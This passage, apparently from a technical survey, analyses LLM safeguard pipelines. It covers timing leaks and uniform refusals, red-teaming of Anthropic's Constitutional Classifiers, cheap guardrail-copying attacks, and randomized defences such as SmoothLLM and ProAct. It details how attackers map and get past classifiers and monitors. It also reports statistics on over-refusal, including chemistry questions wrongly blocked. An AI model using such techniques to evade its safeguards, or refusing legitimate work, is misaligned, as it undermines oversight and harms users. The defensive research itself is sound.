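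With an ε of 0.1, a single guess is right at most 55% of the time. But if the timings are independent, an attacker who sends the same request 101 times and takes the majority guess would be right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 repeats about 99.9%. Keeping the timing leak small therefore hides the layer only if something else, such as account monitoring, makes hundreds of repeats difficult.

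Delaying a refusal leaves another possible leak. *Isonomy* describes attacks that time other requests queued behind a trial request to detect whether the server saved work on it, even when the server hides the trial request's own timing. These attacks concern stored computation, but a guardrail that blocks a request before the model runs also saves work, so similar attacks might detect it. Running every stage would avoid this leak, which is one argument for doing the extra computation.

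### What happened when encrypted traffic got uniform errors

Engineers met a similar problem in encrypted web traffic two decades ago. Browsers and web servers protect their traffic with a protocol called TLS, the successor to SSL. In CBC mode, an older form of TLS encryption, the sender adds padding to a message so that it divides into blocks of equal length. The receiver decrypts the message, checks the padding and then checks an authentication code, which shows whether anyone has altered the message.

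Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002) showed that the receiver's error message is a side channel. An attacker who keeps sending altered messages and learns whether each one had valid padding can work out the original text without the key. Knowing which of two checks failed helps the attacker here, as it does in a safeguard pipeline.

Developers responded by returning the same error for both failures. But a receiver that stopped at bad padding still replied sooner, because it skipped the authentication check. In February 2003, a researcher described how to intercept passwords by exploiting this kind of leak. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had just started running the authentication check even when the padding was wrong, to get what its documentation calls "(nearly) uniform timing".

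The TLS 1.1 and 1.2 standards recommended the same precaution, according to Packt's *Lucky 13*, but the authentication check still took very slightly longer for some messages than for others, depending on how much padding the receiver had removed. In *Lucky Thirteen* (2013), AlFardan and Paterson recovered encrypted text by measuring these differences.

The earlier fixes had made errors look alike, which left the leak open but made it much harder to use. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2013) describes the new attack as borderline practical against DTLS, a variant of TLS, and more theoretical against ordinary TLS. At most, a developer of guardrails can reasonably expect to make a leak similarly hard to use.

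Cryptographers had a better solution, which was to encrypt first and then add the authentication code. The receiver can then reject an altered message before looking at the padding, so the attacker learns nothing about the padding. TLS applied the two steps in the wrong order, as ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) explains. Black and Urtubia had already argued for encryption with built-in authentication in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes* (2002), in reply to Vaudenay.

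Safeguard pipelines can't use this solution. An authentication code reliably separates altered messages from genuine ones, but a classifier has to judge whatever text a customer writes and will sometimes be wrong. The response times of a pipeline's layers can differ by a tenth of a second or more, which is far easier to measure than the tiny differences behind Lucky Thirteen. But a language model's response time also varies much more than the time needed to decrypt a message, which makes it easier for a developer to hide these differences.

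### One message for users, separate reasons in the log

If all refusals look alike, the company that runs the system can also lose track of which layer is working. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) show that the total number of refusals can be badly misleading. They sent 100 harmful requests as images of text to a model that can read images. With a guardrail that could also read images, the system refused all 100 requests, and the guardrail had blocked 99 of them. With a guardrail that could read only text, the system still refused 91, but the model produced all of those refusals itself and the guardrail blocked none.

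Zhang and colleagues could separate the two sources of refusals without extra work because their guardrails always returned the same sentence, and they could search the stored replies for it. That method fails once a developer makes the refusals alike. The pipeline then has to record the reason when it blocks a request.

An operator can do this by attaching a random reference number to every request. The user sees only the standard refusal and the number. A log that only the operator can read links the number to the layer that refused, the score it gave and the threshold that applied. The numbers need the same format for all refusals, because a different prefix for each layer would reveal which one refused.

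Existing products keep most of these records. The guardrail in *Persona Guardrail* logs the decision, the boundary it checked, the policy version, the time taken and the final outcome for every interaction. Its routine metrics leave out the text of prompts and replies, which limits the harm to customers if someone steals the metrics. UiPath's *Monitoring guardrails* describes traces where people building AI agents can see which guardrail acted, how serious the detection was and what the guardrail did. A company that wants to hide the layer has to keep such traces away from ordinary users.

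Separate records also help a developer find the source of false positives. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) counts requests blocked at the input, refused by the model, blocked at the output and answered. In one configuration, the input filter blocked 24 harmless prompts that the test's creators had written to sound dangerous, while the model refused only three more, so a developer trying to reduce those mistakes should start with the filter. But the counts alone can't identify a mistake. *Persona Guardrail* points out that estimating a false positive rate requires independently labelled examples.

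Mindgard advises companies to confirm that they can reliably tell guardrail blocks from model refusals. An internal log lets them do this without giving outsiders the same ability. Staff can also use the log to test the disguise by guessing the source of each refusal from what a customer would see, then checking their guesses. If their guesses are no more accurate than labelling every refusal a block, the disguise is working against the signals they tried.

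## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: separating the classifier from the model

Making refusals look alike hides which layer blocked a request but leaves the layers unchanged. Anthropic has tried to make the layers harder to beat by training classifiers that are separate from the model they guard. It published two generations of these Constitutional Classifiers, in January 2025 and January 2026, and paid people to attack both. Attackers seldom succeeded, and the second generation takes very little compute to run. But the tests measured how often attacks got through, not how many queries an attacker needs to map a classifier's decision boundary.

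### Two classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic first tried training a model to resist jailbreaks that had already worked. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that what the model learned did not transfer reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code. Anthropic therefore used separate classifiers.

Training starts from a constitution, a list of rules in plain English that sets out permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One example forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The researchers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they add harmless text from contractors. Including examples from the permitted categories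 improved robustness by more than 40%.

Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic trained further on this data. The input classifier receives the user's request in a template, with the question of whether the request is harmful. It also blocks users' attempts to agree on a code with the model, because the output classifier receives only the answer and might not understand it if it were in code.

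After each token of an answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The pipeline stops the answer once an estimate passes a threshold, and a lower estimate later can't reverse that. Training therefore shifts from using the estimate at each token to using the highest estimate so far, max σ(z_τ) over all tokens τ up to the present one, where z is the classifier's raw score and σ converts it to a probability. The shift is gradual because using the maximum from the start could make training unstable.

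In an automated test of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, in 1.17% of cases the output classifier stopped the answer only after harmful information had appeared.

### Thousands of hours of attacks on the first generation

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting outsiders to attack it and find its weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. The 183 active participants tried to find one jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Participants could earn up to $15,000. They knew the system's architecture. After a first submission, they learned which answers had passed and could try once more.

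Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on their attacks, by Anthropic's estimate, and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but some of the best-scoring attacks succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by getting past the classifiers. Participants reworded questions into nearly harmless ones, or got very long answers that happened to mention enough of the points on the grader's checklist.

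Participants knew which classifiers they faced, so the result did not depend on keeping the architecture secret. However, it required very strict thresholds, which made the prototype refuse about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic could not have sold a product that refused so much.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each classifier contributed, using a random sample of the participants' requests. Claude with its ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the input classifier and the model. The researchers did not report results for the output classifier alone, so these figures can't show how much the two classifiers' misses overlap.

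A later version used smaller classifiers and a constitution about chemical weapons. In automated tests, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computation than the unguarded model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration system for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, describes 339 participants who spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

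Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and gave participants an automated grader to check their answers, which a real attacker would not have. The successes came late, as one would expect if participants were gradually learning where a fixed boundary lay. But Anthropic also announced prizes on the third day, which may have attracted more effort.

On his blog, Simon Willison objected to counting only universal jailbreaks, since an attack that gets answers to only some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In their simple model, an amateur using an unguarded model completes each step with probability 0.95. With the classifiers, the probability falls to 0.77 (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5), based on the best red-teamer's results.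 Over 50 steps, this makes success tens of thousands of times less likely. The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a failure by asking again, so the exact number is less reliable than the general reasoning. It also considers only amateurs, and an attacker who already has most of the expertise may need only one answer.

### Who gets the false positives

The extra 0.38% of refusals did not fall evenly on all users. On chemistry questions from ordinary users, the classifiers blocked another 3.4% that Claude would have answered. On a set of graduate-level chemistry questions, their false positive rate was 26%. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities* went further:

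*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that the demonstration system refused 99.92% of a set of seemingly harmless questions about making organic chemicals. It even refused to name the easiest and safest chemical to make. Yet the classifiers gave little protection against an attacker who trained an open model on other harmless answers from the system, because no single answer contained anything to block.

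These mistakes also make reconnaissance harder to spot. If honest chemists set off the classifier many times a day, a count of blocked requests won't distinguish them from someone testing the boundary. Larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on specialist chemistry at the same level of robustness, so the problem may shrink as classifiers improve.

### Reading the question with the answer

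Further testing exposed a weakness in judging requests and answers separately. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through harmless text, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the question. Such attacks can make the model much less useful. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% and 32% respectively. The loss varied so much that attackers could probably find versions that reduce performance less.

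*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checked the request first, then kept checking the request and answer together as the model wrote. The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the earlier pair because a larger model now processed the answers.

The researchers counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer at least six of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the earlier pair and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate. With so few cases, chance could explain the difference. Even if the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time.

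The time attackers needed offers some further support. Four attacks on the earlier pair got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did, and it took 100 hours.

### A cheap first check

To save computation, Cunningham and colleagues next put a smaller classifier in front. It screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger classifier, which made the final decision. This arrangement, called a cascade, used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. A newer and better optimised second classifier accounted for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself.

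A cascade blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it, so it produces few false positives, but an attacker needs to evade only one classifier. Suppose the first classifier flags 95% of attacks and the second flags 90%, independently. The cascade blocks 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and lets 14.5% through. If either classifier could block an exchange alone, only 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, would get through. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this weakness by making the first classifier so sensitive that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in their own test data.

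In a cascade, the first classifier never refuses anything, so refusals do not directly reveal its boundary to an attacker. From outside, the two classifiers look like one layer, unless the second adds a noticeable delay. But the attacker also has only one layer to get past, so the cascade does not multiply protection as several independent layers would.

Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, using substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence about what a well-equipped attacker could achieve.

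### A probe on the model's activations

Cunningham and colleagues next trained a linear probe, which saved far more. The probe is a very simple classifier that reads Claude's activations, the internal numbers Claude computes as it processes text and from which it produces each next token. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. It estimates the probability of harm as σ(W·ψ + b), where ψ is the list of activations, W the weights and b a constant.

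The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has to compute the activations anyway. The researchers estimate that a probe on an openly available Google model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small external classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Two changes to training made the probe accurate enough to use. The researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not block a harmless answer. They also gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Without this weighting, training would have penalised the probe for classifying the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as harmless.

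The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 saved exchanges from red-teaming. Used alone, it missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching an external classifier that needs far more compute. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Averaging the scores of the probe and the external classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two external classifiers.

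This is probably because two external classifiers tended to perform poorly on the same attacks. Although they were separate models, they processed the same text and had similar training data. The probe's scores agreed less with theirs, even though it depends on the guarded model's activations. In this experiment, using a different kind of evidence increased the independence of the scores more than adding another separate model did.

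Anthropic argues that activations are also harder for an attacker to manipulate than text. The saved exchanges don't test this, because the people who wrote them were not attacking the probe. UK AISI's later, successful attack on Anthropic's deployed classifiers provides slightly more direct evidence. Davies and colleagues report that Anthropic repeated the attack and found, in a preliminary analysis, that probes may resist such attacks better than classifiers that read text.

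### The combined system

In the final version, the probe is the first stage of a cascade and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier. The pipeline then combines the two raw scores as 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier, where a raw score of zero corresponds to a probability of 50%. Suppose an attack mostly evades the external classifier, which scores it −1 (27%), but the probe scores it 2 (88%). The combined score is 0.65 (66%), so the probe can still get the exchange blocked if the threshold is below that.

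The table compares the four systems. Its middle column divides the number of red-teaming queries by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found.

| System | Computation, with the earlier pair as 100 | Queries per high-risk vulnerability | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 53,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
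| Probe with external classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, which needed the most of the four, and about 29 times less than the earlier pair. Anthropic puts the final system's computation at roughly 1% of that for Claude Opus 4's traffic.

The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, comes from a month of scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But the researchers' own version of the earlier pair refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two systems before it. Even with an average this low, refusal rates could still be high in subjects such as organic chemistry.

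Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. This is the best result of the four, but one vulnerability is too few to estimate the true rate well. If the final system were as vulnerable as the earlier pair, red-teamers would still find at most one vulnerability about 15% of the time.

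The later tests were arguably harder to withstand, because participants received practice questions with their grading checklists and the top reward rose to $35,000. The researchers also replaced four of the eight target questions, so the rows of the table do not come from identical tests.

### Independence against context

McKenzie and colleagues withheld the user's request from their output classifier, whereas Cunningham and colleagues included it so that their classifier could catch disguised answers. Each design is vulnerable to a kind of attack that the other blocks.

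If a classifier reads the user's request, an attacker can include text in the request that is addressed to the classifier. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested one such attack against Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier. The attack avoided a block for 84% of harmful biology requests on two of three Claude models, and reduced the model's capability by 10–14%.

Letting a classifier see the request as well as the answer also helps an attacker map it. To test a classifier that receives only answers, the attacker has to get the model to write each variation, and the model may refuse or write something else. With an exchange classifier, the attacker can change a few words of the request and send them directly to the classifier, which makes it easier to tell what effect each change had.

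The red-teaming results still weakly favour giving the classifier context, since the exchange classifier had about half the vulnerability rate of the earlier pair. A developer could also run both kinds, so that an attack would have to get past one classifier that receives the user's question and another that never receives the user's text. Cunningham and colleagues mention this option but chose the simpler design, so its benefit remains unmeasured.

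### What a separate classifier hides

A separate classifier can have private training data, which McKenzie and colleagues recommended as a protection against transfer attacks. Anthropic keeps some details of its system secret, but it has published the training method, an example constitution and the template for the input classifier. An attacker could use the same method to build a similar classifier from an open model. Neither paper on Constitutional Classifiers tests how well an attack developed on such a copy would transfer to Anthropic's system.

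Separation also allows quick updates, because Anthropic can add a rule to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without retraining Claude. Sharma and colleagues did this during development when they noticed weaknesses. An update makes some of an attacker's knowledge outdated, though a classifier retrained on mostly the same data probably keeps much of its old boundary. The probe is less portable because it reads the activations of one particular model, so a new model needs a new probe.

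Between updates, the boundary stays fixed, and anyone with an account can keep querying it. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) measured how quickly someone can copy a classifier from yes-or-no verdicts alone. On six of seven ordinary tasks, including recognising handwritten digits and toxic comments, the copy's error fell roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of queries. At that rate, halving the error takes about four times as many queries. On the seventh task, sorting questions by type, the error fell faster, roughly as 1/L. The copies were simple statistical models, so these rates may not hold for a classifier built from a language model. But keeping the classifier's training data private doesn't prevent this kind of learning, because every verdict can be used to train the copy.

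### Copying a guardrail for less than $85

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, tried to copy the safeguards of the commercial services ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They trained an open-weight Llama model to imitate each service, using the service's replies as feedback. The attack required only ordinary access, and the queries cost less than $85.

The main result is a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 on a multiple-choice test of values covering nine areas of philosophy and ethics. This agreement suggests that the copies had learned the services' general principles. It does not show that they would block the same requests, and requests close to the boundary matter most to an attacker.

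The copies were clearly less safe than the originals on actual attacks. The table gives Llama Guard's toxicity scores for the replies, where lower is safer.

| Service | Jailbreak prompts: original | Jailbreak prompts: copy | Injection prompts: original | Injection prompts: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

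The copy of ChatGPT scored eight times as high as ChatGPT itself on jailbreak prompts. Their scores were much closer on prompt injection, though partly because ChatGPT did worse there.

The copies may also have imitated the model's scoring more than the verdicts of any separate classifier. Yao and colleagues treat everything that shapes a service's replies as its guardrail, and during training they asked each service to score the copy's answers. The experiments show that an outsider can cheaply learn a service's broad policy, but not whether a jailbreak developed on a copy would work on the original service. An attacker would want a copy mainly to develop such jailbreaks.

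Yao and colleagues propose three defences but do not test them. A provider could look for sequences of queries that resemble an attempt to copy the guardrail. It could withhold its answers to suspicious requests or make them less precise, which would also affect honest users whose requests look unusual. Or it could keep changing the guardrail's policy, so that any copy is always out of date. Separate classifiers make this third defence easier, because a developer can replace them without changing the model.

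### Hard to beat, or hard to map

Red-teaming measures part of the effort of mapping the classifiers, since participants had to learn something about them before they could beat them. The 30 hours that one person needed to beat the final system include both that learning and inventing the attack, and the results don't separate the two. A classifier that is hard to map also isn't necessarily hard to beat, since an attacker's first guess could succeed by luck, and one whose boundary is easy to find could still leave little room for harmful requests on the permitted side.

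A direct test of how well attackers can map a classifier would give them a fixed number of queries, then ask them to predict its verdicts on new requests. Repeating the test after an update would show how much of their knowledge still applied. Anthropic has published neither measurement for its Constitutional Classifiers. Its preliminary analysis of UK AISI's attack suggests that choosing at random between two similarly trained classifiers for each request could make the boundary harder to learn. Anthropic found that this may help even when an attacker can beat either classifier alone.

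## Randomised answers: SmoothLLM and other defences that add noise

Developers can make a pipeline harder to map by choosing at random between two classifiers, altering each request at random before the model reads it, adding noise to the decision to block, or giving suspected attackers misleading answers. An attacker who can repeat queries can average out most random noise, often with few extra queries, while honest users have to put up with the noise permanently. Misleading answers have done better in tests, but mainly against automated attacks whose designers had not expected them.

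### Altered copies and a vote

In 2023, an automated search called GCG could find strings of apparently meaningless characters that, added to a harmful request, got a model to answer it. It succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two openly available models. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly replacing 10% of a string's characters reduced the success rate to below 1%.

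SmoothLLM makes N copies of each request and randomly alters a fixed share of the characters in each copy. The model answers every copy, and a judge program marks each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If the average mark is above a threshold, normally 1/2, SmoothLLM returns a randomly chosen answer from those marked 1. Otherwise, it returns a randomly chosen answer from those marked 0.

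If each of N altered copies defeats the attack with probability α, the defence succeeds with probability Σ C(N,t) α^t (1−α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 to N. With ten copies and an α of 0.8, this probability is 99.4%. With an α of 0.4 it is only 37%, slightly worse than using a single altered copy. Voting therefore helps only if the alteration defeats the attack more often than not.

SmoothLLM with eight or ten copies and randomly replaced characters cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on both models. Even two copies reduced it from 98% to 14% on Vicuna. The defence was much less reliable against PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewording the request in ordinary language. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4, probably because a fluent sentence still makes sense with a few wrong letters.

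Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to find one string, whereas SmoothLLM typically runs the model no more than 20 times per request. But the attacker only has to run the search once, while the defender has to run the extra copies for every request. With ten copies, a service that receives a million requests a day would have to run its model ten million times a day. SmoothLLM also makes answers worse. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, using 20 copies with 5% of characters altered reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%.

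SmoothLLM also hides very little from an attacker mapping the pipeline, because the vote averages out the randomness. In the example with ten copies and an α of 0.8, the same request gets the same verdict more than 99 times in 100. The defence breaks fragile attacks, but an attacker who finds a sturdier one can recognise it almost at once.

Later versions try to alter requests without losing their meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) takes a vote among the model's answers to reworded copies of the request. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the numbers that represent each word inside the model, partly because most related defences need a second language model, which adds computation and may itself need defending.

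In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) scramble each copy and then repair it, for instance by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it. They also calculate that, with N copies, the chance of failure stays below ε if each copy's reliability, α, is at least 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/2N). For a 1% chance of failure, α must be 0.98 with ten copies or 0.80 with 26 to meet this condition.

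The guarantee is only as reliable as its value of α, and an attacker who knows about the defence will look for requests that still work after being altered. Lin and colleagues report that their method also did very well against adaptive attacks, but they ran those attacks themselves, and an outsider with more time might find stronger ones.

### How averaging defeated randomised image classifiers

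Robey and colleagues had also tested an adaptive attack, which they developed on a simplified substitute for SmoothLLM. It worked no better on the real defence than an ordinary attack. This is weak evidence that SmoothLLM is strong, because designers of randomised defences for image classifiers had also reported that adaptive attacks failed, and they turned out to be wrong about how strong their defences were.

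Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to see can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Attackers find these changes by following the gradient, which shows how altering each pixel would affect the classifier's answer. Random noise changes the gradient's direction each time it is computed, so attacks that compute it only once fail.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven appeared strong because their gradients were unusable. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

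One of the six resized each image at random and added a random border. Its designers dismissed an attack that covered many more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out by averaging. If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the average result, ∇E[f(t(x))], equals the average of the gradients, E[∇f(t(x))], so the attacker can estimate it from a sample of transformations. The classifier's accuracy fell to zero, from 32.8% under the designers' own strongest attack, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

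Another defence randomly switched off parts of the network. Averaging just ten samples at each step gave a usable gradient, and accuracy again fell to zero.

The attackers knew how the defence made its random choices, but not which ones it would make. A fresh random choice resembles a cryptographic key, except that a classifier must give roughly the right answer whatever the choice, while a cipher is useless to anyone without the key. An attacker who finds an attack that works for most of the choices doesn't need to know which one the defence will make.

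Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of an unusable gradient, such as simple attacks doing better than sophisticated ones. Other researchers began to use the list as a test and assumed that a defence with none of the signs was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the signs don't cover every case, so a defence based on noise can pass the test and still fail against a better attack.

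The image attackers had the classifier itself and could take as many samples as they liked, while someone attacking a commercial chatbot pays for each query and may lose the account. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, and say that a defence that takes ten times longer to beat is no more robust. That seems right when the attacker has a copy of the system. With a hosted model, ten times as many queries also cost ten times as much and give the attacker ten times as many chances to be detected, so it matters how many extra queries the noise forces the attacker to make.

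### Noise in the decision to block

Suppose a pipeline independently reverses each of its verdicts with probability q, where q is less than 1/2. An attacker sends the same request n times and takes the majority verdict. This can mislead the attacker only if at least half of the n verdicts are reversed. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Lin and colleagues also used, the probability of this is at most exp(−2n(1/2 − q)²).

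For a 1% chance of error, the attacker therefore needs n ≥ ln(100) / (2(1/2 − q)²). With q = 0.2, that is 4.605/0.18, or 26 repeats. With q = 0.4, it is 4.605/0.02, or 231. The exact numbers are about half as large, because the inequality is conservative.

Reversing verdicts in both directions with q = 0.2 would let through one in five of the harmful requests the classifier had correctly identified, so a developer would more sensibly add refusals only. But then a single pass shows that the classifier allowed the request, because the noise never lets anything through. If the classifier would allow a request, the chance that three repeats are all refused is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so three refusals in a row are good evidence that the block is real.

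The table shows what this means for an attacker who wants to test 300 variations of a request, at one cent per query.

| Noise | Repeats per variation | Total queries | Cost | Harmless requests refused because of noise | Blocked requests let through by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 300 | $3 | 0% | 0% |
| Adds refusals, q = 0.2 | up to 3 | up to 900 | up to $9 | 20% | 0% |
| Reverses verdicts, q = 0.2 | 26 | 7,800 | $78 | 20% | 20% |
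| Reverses verdicts, q = 0.4 | 231 | 69,300 | $693 | 40% | 40% |

Refusing a fifth of all harmless requests adds at most $6 to the attacker's costs. Even the setting in the last row, which would make the product useless, adds less than $700. An attacker could also save money by stopping early when the first few verdicts agree. The increase in queries matters more than the money, because account monitoring can look for bursts of identical requests.

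A developer can stop exact repeats from helping an attacker by fixing the noise for each input. The pipeline would calculate the noise from the request's text and a secret key, so the same text would always get the same verdict. But adding one comma to the request produces fresh noise while barely changing the classifier's underlying score. An attacker can therefore learn about as much from 26 trivially different versions as from 26 exact repeats without fixed noise.

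If the developer ignored punctuation and capital letters when calculating the noise, the attacker would lose the easiest variants but could still use paraphrases. The developer could also give every request with a similar meaning the same noise, but this would only move the boundary for that subject to a new fixed position. The attacker can map the new boundary as easily as the old one, and it is the only one they need to get past.

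Noise could also affect only borderline cases. The pipeline might choose its blocking threshold at random for each request, say between 0.45 and 0.55, instead of reversing verdicts. Requests that score well outside that range get the same verdict every time, so most honest users notice nothing.

Unfortunately, the random threshold lets an attacker roughly estimate the classifier's score for a request from how often the pipeline blocks it. With a fixed threshold of 0.50, requests that score 0.46 and 0.49 both pass, and an attacker who sees only verdicts can't tell them apart. With the random threshold, the pipeline blocks the 0.46 request 10% of the time and the 0.49 request 40% of the time. Sending each request about 20 times would usually show which scored lower.

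Choosing at random between two classifiers, the idea from Anthropic's preliminary analysis, has a similar advantage for honest users because it creates uncertainty only where the classifiers disagree. An attacker could again find out which requests those are by repeating them. But a small change that helps against one classifier would not always help against the other, which could slow the mapping even if it doesn't stop it.

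### When a random answer helps the attacker

Suppose a deterministic pipeline misses 2% of harmful requests. If it blocks a request, it will block the same words every time. If the pipeline instead lets each harmful request through at random 2% of the time, the average miss rate is the same, but resending a blocked request can now work. Over 50 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

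The same thing happens when a system picks one of two classifiers at random to check each request. An attack that beats only one of them gets through half the time, and has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in seven tries. Running both classifiers on every request and blocking whatever either flags would stop that attack every time, but it would use twice as much computation and produce more false positives. Choosing at random is a compromise that makes sense when a developer worries more about someone learning the boundary than about someone retrying a request.

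If monitoring closes the account after ten tries, the attacker's chance of success falls from 64% to 18%. Noise that only adds refusals doesn't give the attacker this chance, because retrying can't get through a request that would be refused without the noise.

### Honest users and people who test the system

Honest users can also average out the noise by asking again. If each request has a 20% chance of being refused at random, a second attempt usually works, and people soon learn to make one. Repeating a refused request would then become normal and would no longer help distinguish attackers from customers. Automated software would also need to retry, and a developer investigating a customer's complaint might find that the request now works.

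Randomness also makes reports from security testers harder to confirm. Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that works one time in five. A staff member who tries it three times has a 51% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close the report. Recording the random choice behind each verdict in the internal log would let staff replay the exact case.

Measuring the system's overall safety takes more work as well. If a randomised pipeline lets a given attack through 2% of the time, estimating that rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 runs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks and reviews judged attacks by their success rate alone, and warns that an attack that does well in one setting may not succeed consistently across runs. It proposes repeating each attack several times on each harmful prompt and reporting how widely the success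 rates vary from prompt to prompt. Few tests of randomised defences do this, so small differences between defences are hard to trust.

### Misleading answers

Averaging works because a noisy verdict is still right more often than wrong. A defence can avoid this weakness by giving a consistently false signal. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes ProAct, a system that replaces refusals with answers that look like successful jailbreaks but contain nothing harmful.

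ProAct first checks whether the model has refused a request on safety grounds. If so, a second model writes a fake answer from a short summary of the subject rather than from the request itself. This might be a meaningless string of code that supposedly contains the instructions. A third model judges whether the fake looks harmful and relevant, and sends it back for improvement if it doesn't.

Automated attacks typically use a language model to judge whether each answer is good enough. When this judge accepts a fake, the attack stops and reports success. The table gives the success rates of two attacks, PAIR and X-Teaming, on 100 harmful requests. X-Teaming spreads a request over several turns of conversation.

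| Model | PAIR: without ProAct | PAIR: with ProAct | X-Teaming: without ProAct | X-Teaming: with ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46% | 4% | 99% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% | 1% | 100% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4% | 0% | 77% | 13% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1% | 0% | 54% | 29% |

The attack success rate fell below 5% in half of the 96 combinations of model, attack and test set. ProAct did less well against X-Teaming, probably in part because it acts only after a refusal. If a conversation leads the model to a harmful answer without triggering a refusal, ProAct does not produce a fake answer.

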